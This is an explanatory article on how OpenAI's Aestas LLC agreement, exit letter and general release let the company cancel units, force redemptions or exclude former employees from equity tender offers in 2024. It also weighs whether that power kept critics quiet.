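# OpenAI's power to exclude former employees from equity tender offers

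## Why did former OpenAI employees depend on tender offers to sell their equity?

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, pays its employees partly in equity, a stake in the company's future value. The company was not listed on a stock exchange in 2024, so employees turned their equity into cash through tender offers, in which a private company or a group of chosen investors buys equity from its holders at a set price during a set period. That spring, a dispute broke out over OpenAI's power to decide which former employees could take part. Kelsey Piper's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024) first reported on the agreements that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign, and CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* covered the tender offers in June. Former employees feared that the company could exclude its critics. OpenAI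 answered that every eligible holder, current or former, had had the chance to sell at the same price.

### Units, vesting and Aestas

Shareholders in a listed company own a fraction of the business and can sell their shares on any trading day. Employees of private start-ups usually receive shares too, or options to buy them cheaply, but may wait years for a chance to sell, as Vox explained in its second article on the affair, on 22 May 2024. OpenAI's employees instead received profit participation units, which The Information's *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* described as essentially rights to future OpenAI profits. Many employees got more of their pay from these units than from salary, according to a thread by Piper reprinted in *OpenAI*, by the newsletter writer TheZvi.

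Employees had no promise of profits from their units, which they held through a group of holding companies under the name Aestas. The operating agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed on behalf of its manager, opens with a warning to members that the company "may never make a profit", has no duty to make one, and may put all of its cash flow back into research without owing them anything. The warning follows from OpenAI's structure at the time. A nonprofit governed a for-profit subsidiary with capped returns, and the nonprofit's mission took priority over any duty to earn money.

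Employees had to earn each grant of units by staying at the company. Under section 7.5(b) of the agreement, a quarter of the grant vested on the first anniversary, and the rest vested in equal monthly instalments over the next three years. With a hypothetical grant of 4,800 units, an employee would have no vested units until the end of the first year, when 1,200 would vest, and would gain 100 more each month after that. If she left after two and a half years, she would have 3,000 vested units, and the remaining 1,800 would lapse. Each later grant vested on its own schedule, so a long-serving employee could hold several grants at different stages of vesting. The company was free to agree other terms with any member.

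Vested equity is what an employee has earned by working for the agreed time and normally keeps after leaving. Start-up employees tend to think of it much like salary already in the bank. Section 7.4 of the Aestas agreement gave a departing member no right to a redemption or any other payment. Former employees therefore got no money when they left, even if their vested units were never reduced to zero under the agreement's cancellation clauses. A departing member became an "assignee", who kept a claim to a share of any profits that Aestas paid out but could not vote or inspect the company's books.

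### The routes to cash

A public listing would have let her turn her 3,000 units into money, and a takeover might have too, but CNBC reported in June 2024 that no listing was expected soon and that OpenAI was too expensive for anyone to acquire. Given the warning on the agreement's first page, she also had little reason to count on profits. Her remaining option was to sell to a private buyer.

Section 7.2(a) barred a member from transferring any part of her interest, directly or indirectly, without the company's prior consent, and it set no standard that the company had to meet in refusing. The rule covered "any portion of the economics", so she also needed consent to keep the units in her own name and promise a buyer whatever they later paid. Pledging units as security for a loan counted as a partial transfer and required its own paperwork. If she sold without consent, the sale was void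 as against the company, which would not enter the buyer in its records.

Much of this has an innocent explanation. Private companies commonly restrict transfers, often by giving existing investors a right of first refusal, as the law firm Cooley notes in its guide for start-ups, Cooley GO. US securities law also imposes reporting duties on a company with too many holders, and tax law treats a partnership differently once its interests are publicly traded. Section 7.1(c) of the Aestas, LLC agreement therefore barred any transfer, even with the company's consent, that would leave the company with more than 2,000 holders of record or amount to trading on a secondary market. OpenAI could hardly have let its staff trade units freely without restructuring the whole arrangement. But a consent rule lets the company stop a sale, whereas a right of first refusal only changes who buys, and the holder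 still gets her price.

Piper wrote in the thread that, in practice, holders could sell units only at tender offers that OpenAI hosted. CNBC found that former employees who had gone to work for competitors instead sold directly to OpenAI or to investors it had approved beforehand.

### How a tender offer works

In a tender offer, the buyers are usually outside investors, and the company organises the sale. Sometimes the company buys the equity back, often with money it has just raised. The price tends to be close to that of the last funding round, with a discount of 5 to 20 per cent if the sellers hold common stock or an older class of shares, according to *Tender Offers* by the law firm Gunderson Dettmer.

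The company then decides who may sell. A listed company must open a tender offer to all holders of the security and pay them all the same price. Those rules do not apply to private companies, which have broad discretion, although they must describe their criteria to the people who qualify and may have to defend them. They often admit only current employees with at least two years' service and limit each person's sale to around 20 per cent of her vested equity, so that she still has a reason to stay and work. When a company includes former employees, it typically lets them sell up to everything they hold, often because it wants them off its list of shareholders. Under these limits, the employee with 3,000 vested units could sell 600 while employed and all 3,000 after leaving. OpenAI did the opposite in at least two of its rounds, setting a lower limit for former staff than for current staff.

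The offer opens once the board has approved the size and price and the lawyers have prepared the disclosures. Carta's *A founder's guide to the tender offer* describes how holders then have 20 business days to read the documents, take advice and decide how much to sell. The 20 days are a legal minimum, and under the rules that Cooley GO sets out, an offer must stay open for at least 10 business days after a change such as a cut in the amount of stock sought. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has since shortened the minimum window to 10 business days for some private companies' offers, Law360 reports. After the window closes, the organisers settle each seller's allocation and pay out. Allocation matters most when holders want to sell more than the buyers have agreed to buy, because some holders then sell less than they asked to.

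At OpenAI, section 7.9 gave the manager of Aestas control over the amount, terms, timing and price of each sale, and over who the buyers and sellers were.

In December 2024 SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, offered $210 a share for up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI equity. Only people who had received their equity more than two years earlier could sell. Fortune (2024) reported that about 400 current and former employees stood to benefit. If SoftBank bought the full amount, they would receive an average of about $4 million each.

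### The first three rounds

OpenAI had held three tender offers by the time the dispute began. According to CNBC, the first took place in mid-2021, the second between April and June 2023, and the third between November 2023 and March 2024. The 2021 sale valued the company at $14 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, the startup behind ChatGPT, discusses tender offer* (2023).

The Information reported that investors in the second round bought shares at a valuation of roughly $27 billion. The round had begun the previous autumn, alongside talks to raise billions of dollars from Microsoft. Reports of the round's size differ. Babu, in *OpenAI closes $300 million funding round at $27 billion-$29 billion valuation*, relayed a figure of just over $300 million, while Mohamed (2023), in *OpenAI's Recent Share Sale For Employees Was 65% Larger Than Previously Reported*, summarised a later Business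 Insider story that put it at $495 million.

The third round, led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) reported in mid-February that the deal was complete, after a delay. Investors had wanted to buy more shares than were on offer, according to Fortune (2023), so if a former employee could not sell in that round, a shortage of buyers was probably not the reason.

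The spacing of the rounds matters as much as the prices, and nearly two years passed between the first and second. OpenAI told employees that it would try to hold a tender offer about once a year, depending on how the company and the market were doing, so anyone who missed one had to wait an uncertain time to sell at an unknown price. Waiting would probably have been profitable in this period, since OpenAI's valuation roughly tripled between the second and third rounds. But former employees still bore the risk, and waiting would not have helped anyone whom OpenAI excluded from every round.

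### May 2024

The two leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team, which sought ways to control AI systems much smarter than people, resigned in the week of 13 May 2024. Ilya Sutskever, also a co-founder and the chief scientist, left with a conventional message of goodwill. Jan Leike at first wrote only "I resigned", but on 17 May he added that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Other members of the company's safety and policy teams had already left, and former employees had given the public almost no explanation.

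Piper reported a reason for the silence the same day. She had seen the exit agreement OpenAI gave departing employees, which bound signers for life to confidentiality and non-disparagement, a promise not to make damaging statements about the company. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which was likely worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit because he lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it neared artificial general intelligence, confirmed publicly that he had given up what would probably have been a huge sum to leave without signing.

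After the article appeared, an OpenAI spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources thought this was a change of policy. When Piper asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied only that the statement "reflects reality".

Altman responded publicly on the afternoon of 18 May in a post that TheZvi reproduced in full. He acknowledged that the company's exit documents had included a provision on "potential equity cancellation", and wrote that he had not known about it but should have. He said OpenAI was already rewriting the paperwork, and that any former employee who had signed one of the old agreements and was worried about it could contact him. He also wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", and that the company had never clawed any back and would not do so if someone refused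 to sign.

Altman's promise was about keeping equity, and his post did not mention tender offers. The employee with 3,000 vested units would still own all of them, but under section 7.2(a) she would still need OpenAI's consent to sell any. Former employees quickly noticed this. Those who spoke to Piper wanted an apology, a release from the agreement, and confirmation from OpenAI that they could sell at the next tender offer. Four days after Altman's post, Vox pointed out that a company could bar someone from every future sale and still truthfully deny that it had clawed back her equity.

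## What did OpenAI's documents allow it to do to people who left?

OpenAI could exclude former employees from share sales, cancel their vested units, or buy the units back at a time of its choosing. These powers came from the Aestas agreement of 10 April 2023, and OpenAI used them through an exit letter and a contract called a general release. Vox published examples of all three documents in May 2024.

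### From member to assignee

Under section 7.3 of the Aestas, LLC agreement, an employee who was a member could withdraw only with the company's consent, but the company could require her to withdraw once it no longer employed her. In the exit letter (OpenAI, 2024), the manager of the holding company "hereby deems you a 'Withdrawn Member'" from the last day of employment. Section 7.4 then made her an assignee, and her units became subject to several clauses that did not apply to current staff.

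The most severe provision was section 7.5(c). A withdrawn member had 60 days to sign a general release of claims. If she missed the deadline, the agreement reduced her units to zero as of the day she left, and she had to return any profits that Aestas had paid her after that day. The employee with 3,000 vested units would have had none. The company had no choice under the clause, since the units "shall be cancelled". OpenAI maintained that it had never cancelled the units of people who did not sign. If so, it had not been applying the clause as written.

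Section 7.5(d) gave OpenAI another way to reduce a member's stake to zero. It applied to members whom the company had removed for "Cause", or because it had determined in good faith that their continued membership would be materially adverse to its interests. It also covered some technical breaches, such as dividing a stake among more than ten owners. Vox described the clause as covering any employee whom the company terminated, which is broader than the text. Disclosing confidential information was a ground for removal but not, by itself, for cancellation under this clause. "Materially adverse" is a broad phrase, and a former employee who planned to criticise OpenAI might well have worried about it. But the exit letter cited none of these grounds, so the 60-day deadline was the more immediate threat to someone who had simply resigned.

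### What the general release added

A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue over past events, and section 7.5(c) described it in similar terms. Piper noted in her thread that even someone who read the onboarding paperwork closely might have expected to sign nothing more.

Under OpenAI's release, departing employees gave up known and unknown legal claims, including claims for discrimination, retaliation and whistleblowing. They could still file complaints with government agencies, but they waived any money that might result.

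Other paragraphs restricted what she could say and do for the rest of her life. Paragraph 10 required her to keep the terms secret "now and forever". She could tell her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, but she was liable if one of them told anyone else. Under paragraph 14 she agreed not to interfere with OpenAI's relations with its staff, suppliers or investors. She also agreed not to make disparaging or derogatory statements to any third party about OpenAI, its officers, employees or equity holders, "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The paragraph listed disparaging statements separately from defamatory ones and made no exception for true statements, so an accurate criticism could have been a breach. It did make exceptions for rights protected by labour law and for orders from a court or government agency.

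Under paragraph 11, if OpenAI established that the employee had broken these promises, it could recover whatever she had received under the release, expressly including equity, along with its legal fees. Under paragraph 1, she received only the vested units she had already earned. Signing therefore kept the 3,000 units from being cancelled at 60 days, but OpenAI could still try to recover them years later if she spoke out. Any dispute would go to arbitration in San Francisco, and the loser would generally pay the winner's costs.

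It is doubtful that OpenAI was entitled to demand all this. Section 7.5(c) required a release "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", which OpenAI could read as permission to add terms. But the same clause required only a release of claims, and it barred the company from using the release to diminish a former member's rights over anything that happened after she left. A lifelong duty of silence is hard to describe as a release of past claims. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2024), in *OpenAI Fallout*, relayed a lawyer's further objection that a valid contract needs an exchange and a shared understanding of its terms, while OpenAI was offering people their own equity in return for promises that a general release does not usually contain.

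### Seven days to sign

Few departing employees had time to work through such arguments. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days, although the Aestas agreement and the exit letter both allowed 60. One employee asked for another week and was told that the release "requires your signature within 7 days". A second asked for two more weeks, and an OpenAI representative answered that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book".

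By signing, the employee also declared that she was not under duress and that she had either had a lawyer or chosen not to have one. The one-week deadline left little time to find a lawyer. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI extended the deadline when people challenged it, but an employee who took the first email at face value would not have known that an extension was possible.

Mowshowitz also spoke to someone who drafts this type of employment agreement. That person began by defending OpenAI's approach as mostly standard and thought anyone who received equity should expect a non-disparagement clause, but objected to OpenAI presenting one as part of a release of claims and called the seven-day limit highly unusual. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that it was "egregious and unusual" for a company to threaten to claw back vested equity.

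### From cancellation to exclusion

Most former employees gave in and signed. One man, whom Vox did not name, declined to sign the first agreement and sought legal counsel. OpenAI then dropped its threat to cancel his units but sent him new documents with a different threat. If he had vested units and did not sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or in any other sale the company arranged. CNBC saw the same wording and found another condition in the exit paperwork. To take part in a sale, a former employee had to comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI".

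The threat to exclude the man from tender offers had a firmer basis in the Aestas agreement than the earlier threat to cancel his units. Section 7.9(a) let the manager choose the sellers and provided only that vested units "may be eligible" for sale. It set out no grounds for exclusion and did not require notice, reasons, or even the good-faith judgement that the company had to make before removing a member as harmful to its interests. OpenAI could therefore exclude him simply by leaving him off the list of sellers, whereas cancelling his units might have required it to defend its version of a general release before an arbitrator.

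Signing the release did not give anyone a right to sell. An employee who signed on the first day was still an assignee, and the manager could still exclude her. The condition that she comply with company policies made her position even less certain, because OpenAI would decide whether she had complied. The new documents also described signing the release as "required by company policy", so refusing to sign might itself have counted as non-compliance.

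Excluding the man from tender offers was still a lesser penalty than cancelling his units. He would have kept the units, his claim to any profits, and the chance to sell after a stock market listing.

Vox asked OpenAI whether it had used this tactic or planned to. A spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been eligible to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". The reply did not address people who had refused to sign. By June, OpenAI's statement to CNBC also said that "what they signed at departure" made no difference, but only for former employees who were "eligible". Vox could not establish who had authorised the threat and did not report that OpenAI ever carried it out.

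### Forced redemption and the $0 filings

Section 7.8(g) also let the company redeem any assignee's interest, or cause its sale, "at any time and in its sole and absolute discretion", for cash equal to its fair market value. This applied even to assignees who had signed the release. CNBC (2024) reported that OpenAI backed away from this provision in June 2024. In late May, one former employee had written to ask whether the company would force anyone to sell at fair market value, and in what circumstances. He had received no answer when CNBC published its article on 11 June, although OpenAI said it was responding to individual inquiries.

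Former employees told CNBC that each time they received a grant of units, they had to send the US tax authority a document giving the grant's fair market value as $0. CNBC saw a copy of the document. Alarmed, the former employees asked OpenAI whether this official value meant it could take their units for nothing.

The filing has an ordinary explanation. It resembles an 83(b) election, in which someone who receives unvested equity chooses to pay US tax on its value when it is granted instead of as it vests. OpenAI's units appear to have worked like a profits interest, a common form of partnership equity that gives the holder a share only of profits and growth after the grant. A profits interest is usually valued at what the holder would receive if the partnership sold everything on the grant date and distributed the proceeds, which is $0 because there has been no growth yet. If a company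 is worth $10 billion when it grants the units and $15 billion three years later, the units are worth $0 by this measure at the start but later carry a claim to part of the $5 billion gain.

A value of $0 at grant is weak evidence of the price of a later redemption. Section 7.8(g) referred to the value of the interest being redeemed. After investors had bought units in a tender offer, OpenAI would have struggled to argue that similar units were worthless.

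A low price was a more realistic danger. The pages of the agreement that became public do not define fair market value or specify who was to determine it. An assignee could not see the company's books. Once a year she could pay an accounting firm to review the accounts, but only to confirm that she had received the distributions she was due, so she would have had little evidence to dispute the company's figure. Even a buyout at a fair price could have cost her a lot of money if it came before the units rose in value. If the price of units rose as fast as OpenAI's valuation, a former employee bought out at the price of the second tender offer would have received about a third as much as she could have by selling in the third offer.

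OpenAI told CNBC that it had never "required a repurchase at $0". This denial covered the worst case but did not rule out that the company had forced a repurchase at some other price.

### What the executives knew

Altman wrote on 18 May that he had not known about the cancellation provision. In a message to staff that leaked to Vox, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, acknowledged that the provision had been in place since 2019. He wrote that "the team" had caught it about a month earlier, and that the long delay "is on me". He later told Vox that the company was sorry for the distress it had caused.

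Kwon's signature is the hardest to reconcile with ignorance of the terms. He signed the exit letter as general counsel, alongside Diane Yoon, the vice president of people. The letter is short and states plainly that the departing employee must sign a release within 60 days to keep her vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the general release, according to Vox, and its first paragraph offers the employee only the equity she has already vested.

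Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI claimed to have noticed the problem in February 2024 and to have begun updating its documents in April, which does not match Kwon's "month ago". Lightcap signed a release with the old terms as late as 29 April, so on either account OpenAI was probably still using the paperwork after someone there had recognised that it was wrong.

The evidence about Altman is less direct. He signed three times at the end of the Aestas agreement, once for the manager, OpenAI GP, and twice for the members, on whose behalf OpenAI GP had authority to sign. The signatures show that he approved the agreement, but not that he read the cancellation clauses on page 51, since chief executives sign many long documents that their lawyers have prepared.

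Gizmodo thought the documents suggested that Altman knew about the clauses. Mowshowitz went further and called the executives' denials highly implausible, because lawyers would not insert such an unusual clause without consulting anyone. His post also includes the argument that Altman could not have believed that everyone who left had promised silence for free. This is a good point if Altman knew that they were all making the promise, but the signatures do not establish that he did. Mowshowitz also quoted an opposing argument, that the terms were so damaging that they were almost certain to come out, and a shrewd executive would not knowingly have set himself up for that. He gave it little weight, and it is weak evidence, since the terms had stayed secret for years. When Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the agreement without Altman's knowledge, the company did not answer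 directly.

In 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees asked to submit a brief in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder, had brought against the company over its move away from its nonprofit origins. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reported that one of them, the researcher Todor Markov, declared in a court filing that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the non-disparagement agreements and how involved he was in them. OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegation.

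According to Futurism, Altman told an all-hands meeting that he had not known of the clause, and immediately afterwards Vox published the documents with his signature. On this account, Markov heard the denial himself but inferred from documents that anyone could read that it was a lie. By 2025 he was working for a competitor, Anthropic, but he was not obviously acting out of self-interest, since he told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won.

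The judge refused to accept the brief. According to *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, she found in her order that the brief contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues then before the court.

Musk's case against OpenAI and Altman went to trial in 2026, and Altman testified in May. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him whether he had a history of being deceptive in business, and that Musk's team spent much of its time on the board's brief removal of Altman in 2023. No outlet appears to have reported any testimony from him about the exit agreements. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that on 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find for OpenAI and Altman, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late. The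 verdict did not settle what Altman had known about the exit paperwork.

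## Did control over share sales give OpenAI leverage over its critics?

Control over share sales gave former employees with unsold units a financial reason not to anger OpenAI, and the company used the threat of exclusion at least once to press someone into signing. No outlet appears to have reported that OpenAI actually shut a critic out of a sale. Former staff disagree about how much the fear of losing money kept them quiet.

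### How an unused power could silence people

CNBC reported that many early employees had millions of dollars at stake. Since OpenAI controlled the only practical way to sell units, anyone who still held them needed to avoid antagonizing the company. In *OpenAI Fallout*, Mowshowitz called this power OpenAI's "ace in the hole", because the company still had it after promising not to cancel anyone's units. He thought cancelling someone's units would have exposed the whole arrangement even if OpenAI had won in court. Excluding someone from a sale was much less likely to lead to a public fight.

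Control over share sales could discourage criticism even if OpenAI never excluded anyone. Suppose a former employee holds $12 million of units and is considering publishing a critical essay. She thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that OpenAI would respond by barring her from future sales, and units she cannot sell are worth half as much to her. The essay then has an expected cost of $300,000, which is 5 per cent of the $6 million she would lose if barred. Most of any benefit from the essay would go to other people. A commenter on *OpenAI Fallout* made a similar point in defence of those who had signed the release, asking who would pay millions for the right to post criticism that hardly anyone would read.

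She would also have had trouble finding out what the real chance was. The former employee who wrote to OpenAI in late May 2024 about forced sales also asked whether it would exclude people from tender offers "under any circumstances", and if so, which. He said that he and others could not yet "feel safe from retaliation against us via our vested equity". OpenAI could have removed much of the fear with a short written commitment, such as the one Piper proposed in Vox, not to exclude anyone for refusing to sign a document or for criticising the company.

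On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, asked the whole industry for something similar. Their open letter, reprinted in full in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, called on companies not to retaliate against criticism about risk "by hindering any vested economic benefit". The phrase is broad enough to cover blocking a sale as well as cancelling a unit. The signatories argued that, without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold these companies to account, and that whistleblower laws did not help them much because those laws focus on illegal activity. Four current and two former OpenAI employees signed anonymously. OpenAI could not fire the former employees, so they may have been worried about their equity, but they could equally have feared a lawsuit or trouble with a new employer.

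### What former staff said

Kokotajlo, who signed the letter under his own name, had already had to choose between his equity and his freedom to speak. In a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced, he wrote that he and his wife "thought hard about it" and decided that his freedom to speak mattered more. He told OpenAI that he considered the policy unethical. His refusal shows that financial pressure did not silence everyone, but he faced losing his units, a heavier penalty than exclusion from a sale.

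Jacob Hilton, another signatory, had accepted OpenAI's release agreement when he left, and the company later freed him from its non-disparagement clause. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, tried to establish which former employees were still bound. In a comment on the post, Hilton argued that enforcing the agreement would have looked extremely bad for OpenAI, so its main effect depended on how constrained people felt, which outsiders could not see well. When another commenter asked why so few people had announced that they had been freed, Hilton listed "additional avenues for retaliation" among the reasons. He also thought that some were taking their time, that most did not want to be linked to a controversy, and that most had no wish to disparage a former employer. He expected OpenAI to clear up the remaining problems soon.

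The best evidence against the leverage argument comes from Beth Barnes, the head of research at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. She had also signed the release. She sold all her OpenAI equity in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work, and was "pretty sure" it had never occurred to her that the company could stop her. As far as she could recall, fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions. She thought criticism of AI companies was suppressed more by confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power over collaborators and colleagues, and researchers' wish to be seen as neutral experts.

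Few people seem to have studied the clauses on tender offers before May 2024, and the threat of exclusion could not deter those who did not know about it. OpenAI's leverage was therefore probably weak over people like Barnes and strong over those who had argued with the company about their exit papers. Former employees then learned about the power from press coverage, so fear of exclusion may well have been greatest in the weeks after the story broke.

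Barnes's account also supports the critics because it shows that even someone who wanted to be rid of her stake had to wait for OpenAI to open a sale. She would have sold earlier, but opportunities were only intermittent, and OpenAI did not let her donate her units, put them in a charitable fund or give them to another employee. In September 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80 per cent of whatever they brought in. According to CNBC, the company ran "donation rounds" in which current employees could give some vested equity to charity, but any future rounds would probably be for active employees only, according to internal messages.

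Mowshowitz suggested in *OpenAI Fallout* that the board's removal of Altman in November 2023 might have lasted if former employees had been free to speak, because they might have backed up the board's complaint about his honesty. This is guesswork, and the tender offer pending at the time gave current staff an obvious reason to want the company to hold together, whether or not anyone feared being excluded.

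### Three groups of sellers

OpenAI had treated former employees differently from current ones in its earlier share sales, whether or not they had criticised the company. An internal document that CNBC obtained, "Overview and Recap of OpenAI's Tender Process", divided sellers into three groups.

| Seller | How they sold | Reported limit |
|---|---|---|
| Current employees | Tender offer | $10 million in at least two rounds |
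| Former employees | Tender offer, typically months later | $2 million in at least two rounds |
| Former employees at competitors | Direct sale to OpenAI or an investor it had approved | Not reported |

Former employees could sell up to $2 million of units in a round, and current employees up to $10 million. The difference didn't affect someone with $1 million of units, but it had a large effect on a former employee with $12 million. At a constant price, she would need six rounds to sell everything, while a current employee with the same holding would need two. If OpenAI held a round every year, as it hoped to, the current employee would finish one year after the first sale and the former employee five years after.

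If the price rose, she would need longer to sell all her units. With a 20 per cent gain between rounds, her remaining $10 million would be worth $12 million again by the next one, so she could sell $2 million every year and never sell her whole holding. This would not be much of a punishment, since she would be getting richer, but she would still need OpenAI's permission to sell most of her wealth. Mowshowitz advised former employees to sell at the next opportunity because they were "still in a bind" until they had sold everything, but under the lower limit people with large holdings could not sell everything at once.

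OpenAI said it handled the groups separately, with current employees first, to avoid delaying their sale and to learn how much they wanted to sell before it committed to terms for former employees. This is sensible if demand from buyers is limited, and it could justify a lower limit in a round with few buyers. It is less convincing for the third round, if the lower limit applied then, because investors wanted to buy more than was on offer.

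OpenAI said it kept people at competitors out of the tender offers to protect sensitive information. It said the law required it to share certain information with every buyer and seller in the same offer, and in the past this had included detailed financial data and unannounced negotiations with Microsoft. This is the better of the two explanations, because a rival could learn a good deal from that information, and a direct sale let the former employee get some money without seeing it. But a direct sale still needed OpenAI's cooperation, and secrecy cannot explain why a former employee who had become a teacher could sell only a fifth as much as a colleague who had stayed.

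### Who was "eligible"?

OpenAI's main defence, in its June statement to CNBC, was that it had offered all "eligible" current and former employees the same price, wherever they worked and whatever they had signed. CNBC reported nothing that contradicts the claim about price. But one person can wait five years to sell and another only one, even if both receive the same price per unit. Former employees who sold months after current staff at the same price also risked selling at an outdated price.

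The word "eligible" is a bigger problem, because OpenAI decided who was eligible. The statement would have been true even if OpenAI had barred someone, since that person would not have been eligible. OpenAI had used the same word when it threatened the man who refused to sign, writing that he would "not be eligible" for future sales.

Still, it would have been odd to add that signatures made no difference if everyone who refused to sign was ineligible. The natural reading is that OpenAI had let people who refused sell in the past, which would make the written threat a bluff or a break with its own practice. But there may have been almost no such people. Mowshowitz says everyone had signed until Kokotajlo refused, and Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, after the third round had closed.

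Neither OpenAI's June statement nor its earlier one to Vox mentioned criticism. Mowshowitz pointed out in May that former employees might still have to be "playing nice with OpenAI" to sell. In June the company said only that it did not expect its practice to change, which Mowshowitz called "not exactly a promise" in *OpenAI #8*. Later that month it set the same limits for current and former employees, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024).

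### How unusual was OpenAI?

Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball" but was far from the only company to do so. He said private companies generally leave themselves a lot of discretion over how they buy back equity. Larry Albukerk, whose firm EB Exchange helps employees sell shares in private companies, agreed that companies have wide latitude if the contract provides for it. He thought OpenAI was unwise to use that latitude against former employees, because current employees would notice how the company might one day treat them.

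Zvi Mowshowitz noted that Rippling, a maker of payroll and personnel software, barred former employees who worked at competitors from selling their shares at all, while OpenAI offered such people another way to sell. Like OpenAI, Rippling said it wanted to avoid sharing information.

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, is a closer parallel. TechCrunch reported in March 2024 that SpaceX could ban current and former employees from tender offers if it decided they had committed "an act of dishonesty against the company" or broken its written policies. A former employee said, much as OpenAI's critics did, that a ban "effectively zeros out your shares" for a long time because SpaceX was in no hurry to go public. Mary Russell, a stock options lawyer, told TechCrunch that such an exclusion sounded unusual.

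SpaceX's rules were in some ways easier on shareholders than OpenAI's. SpaceX named some grounds for a ban, whereas the manager of Aestas could choose sellers without giving a reason. SpaceX also generally held a sale twice a year, so anyone who missed one had a shorter wait for the next. A letter to the company from the investor group CII (2026) shows that SpaceX had filed to list its shares by June 2026, and shareholders in a listed company do not need an invitation to sell.

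The comparison shows that OpenAI's discretion was fairly ordinary for a private company. It does less to justify OpenAI's use of that discretion to make the right to sell depend on a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. None of the three people who defended or explained such rules to reporters addressed their combination with a non-disparagement promise.

The need to recruit also limits how far a company can use share sales against its critics. *OpenAI #8* quotes Ravi Parikh, who argued that $1 million of OpenAI equity was worth far less than $1 million of equity in a rival such as Anthropic, partly because OpenAI controlled who could sell and how much. If recruits came to agree, OpenAI would have to pay them more, and a well-publicised exclusion would have made the problem worse.

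### The non-compete objection

Some lawyers thought OpenAI's treatment of people at competitors might be unlawful, especially in California, where the company is based and most noncompete agreements are void. The objection is that OpenAI made joining a rival more expensive, even though it did not forbid it. One lawyer, who spoke to CNBC anonymously, saw a "plausible argument" for future litigation, and another called the practice "undue pressure".

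In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, approved a rule that seemed likely to strengthen their case. It would have banned non-compete agreements at for-profit companies, including any term that "penalizes a worker" for taking another job. The rule was due to take effect that September, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in August, and the commission abandoned its appeal a year later, leaving them to rely on state law. Whether a separate sales channel counts as a penalty depends on how much people could sell through it and how long they had to wait, and neither figure is public.

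The objection concerns where former employees worked, and OpenAI would have applied the same rule to loyal and hostile ones at Google alike. It overlaps with the complaint about critics mainly because some critics, like Markov, had gone to Anthropic.

### Did OpenAI ever exclude a critic?

The Aestas agreement shows that OpenAI had the power to exclude people, and that OpenAI threatened to use it is clear from the papers the company sent to the man who refused to sign. There is no available evidence that it carried out the threat. Fortune wrote in December 2024 that earlier offers had "penalized" former employees who joined competitors, but that penalty was for where they worked, not for anything they had said.

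Two well-known critics come close to being examples of such leverage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024, says he lost his job over a memo about the company's security. By his account, as summarised by Zvi Mowshowitz, he was about to vest close to $1 million of equity, and OpenAI offered it to him if he signed the exit documents, but he refused. He had no vested units, so OpenAI had no need to exclude him from a tender offer. Kokotajlo did have vested units, which OpenAI let him keep, and Mowshowitz presumed that it would also let him sell them.

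The lack of a known exclusion in the first three rounds is weak evidence that OpenAI showed restraint. Most people who left had promised not to disparage OpenAI or reveal the terms of the release, so OpenAI had few open critics to exclude, and anyone it did exclude would have found it risky to say why in public. After OpenAI began freeing people from the non-disparagement clause in May 2024, an excluded critic could have complained much more freely, which made exclusions harder to keep secret.

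OpenAI has been more willing to deny cancelling equity than to deny excluding critics from tender offers. In the U.S. Senate's *Letter to OpenAI* (2024), dated 22 July, five senators asked Altman to commit to removing any provision that could penalise employees for raising concerns, citing the power to exclude them from tender offers as their example. Kwon, replying for the company, pledged not to enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual, NDTV (2024) reported. He repeated that OpenAI had never cancelled vested equity but did not answer the point about tender offers. Altman's denial the next day also concerned cancellation. He wrote that the company had voided its right to cancel equity and that the right "was never used", according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024).

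By April 2025, OpenAI's remaining leverage did not keep some of its best-informed critics quiet. Fortune (2025) reported that Kokotajlo, Hilton, Saunders and Markov were among the 12 former employees who asked to be heard against OpenAI in Musk's lawsuit. The financial risk Markov described was that his equity could lose value, not that OpenAI would stop him from selling it.

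## What did OpenAI promise, and have later share sales kept to it?

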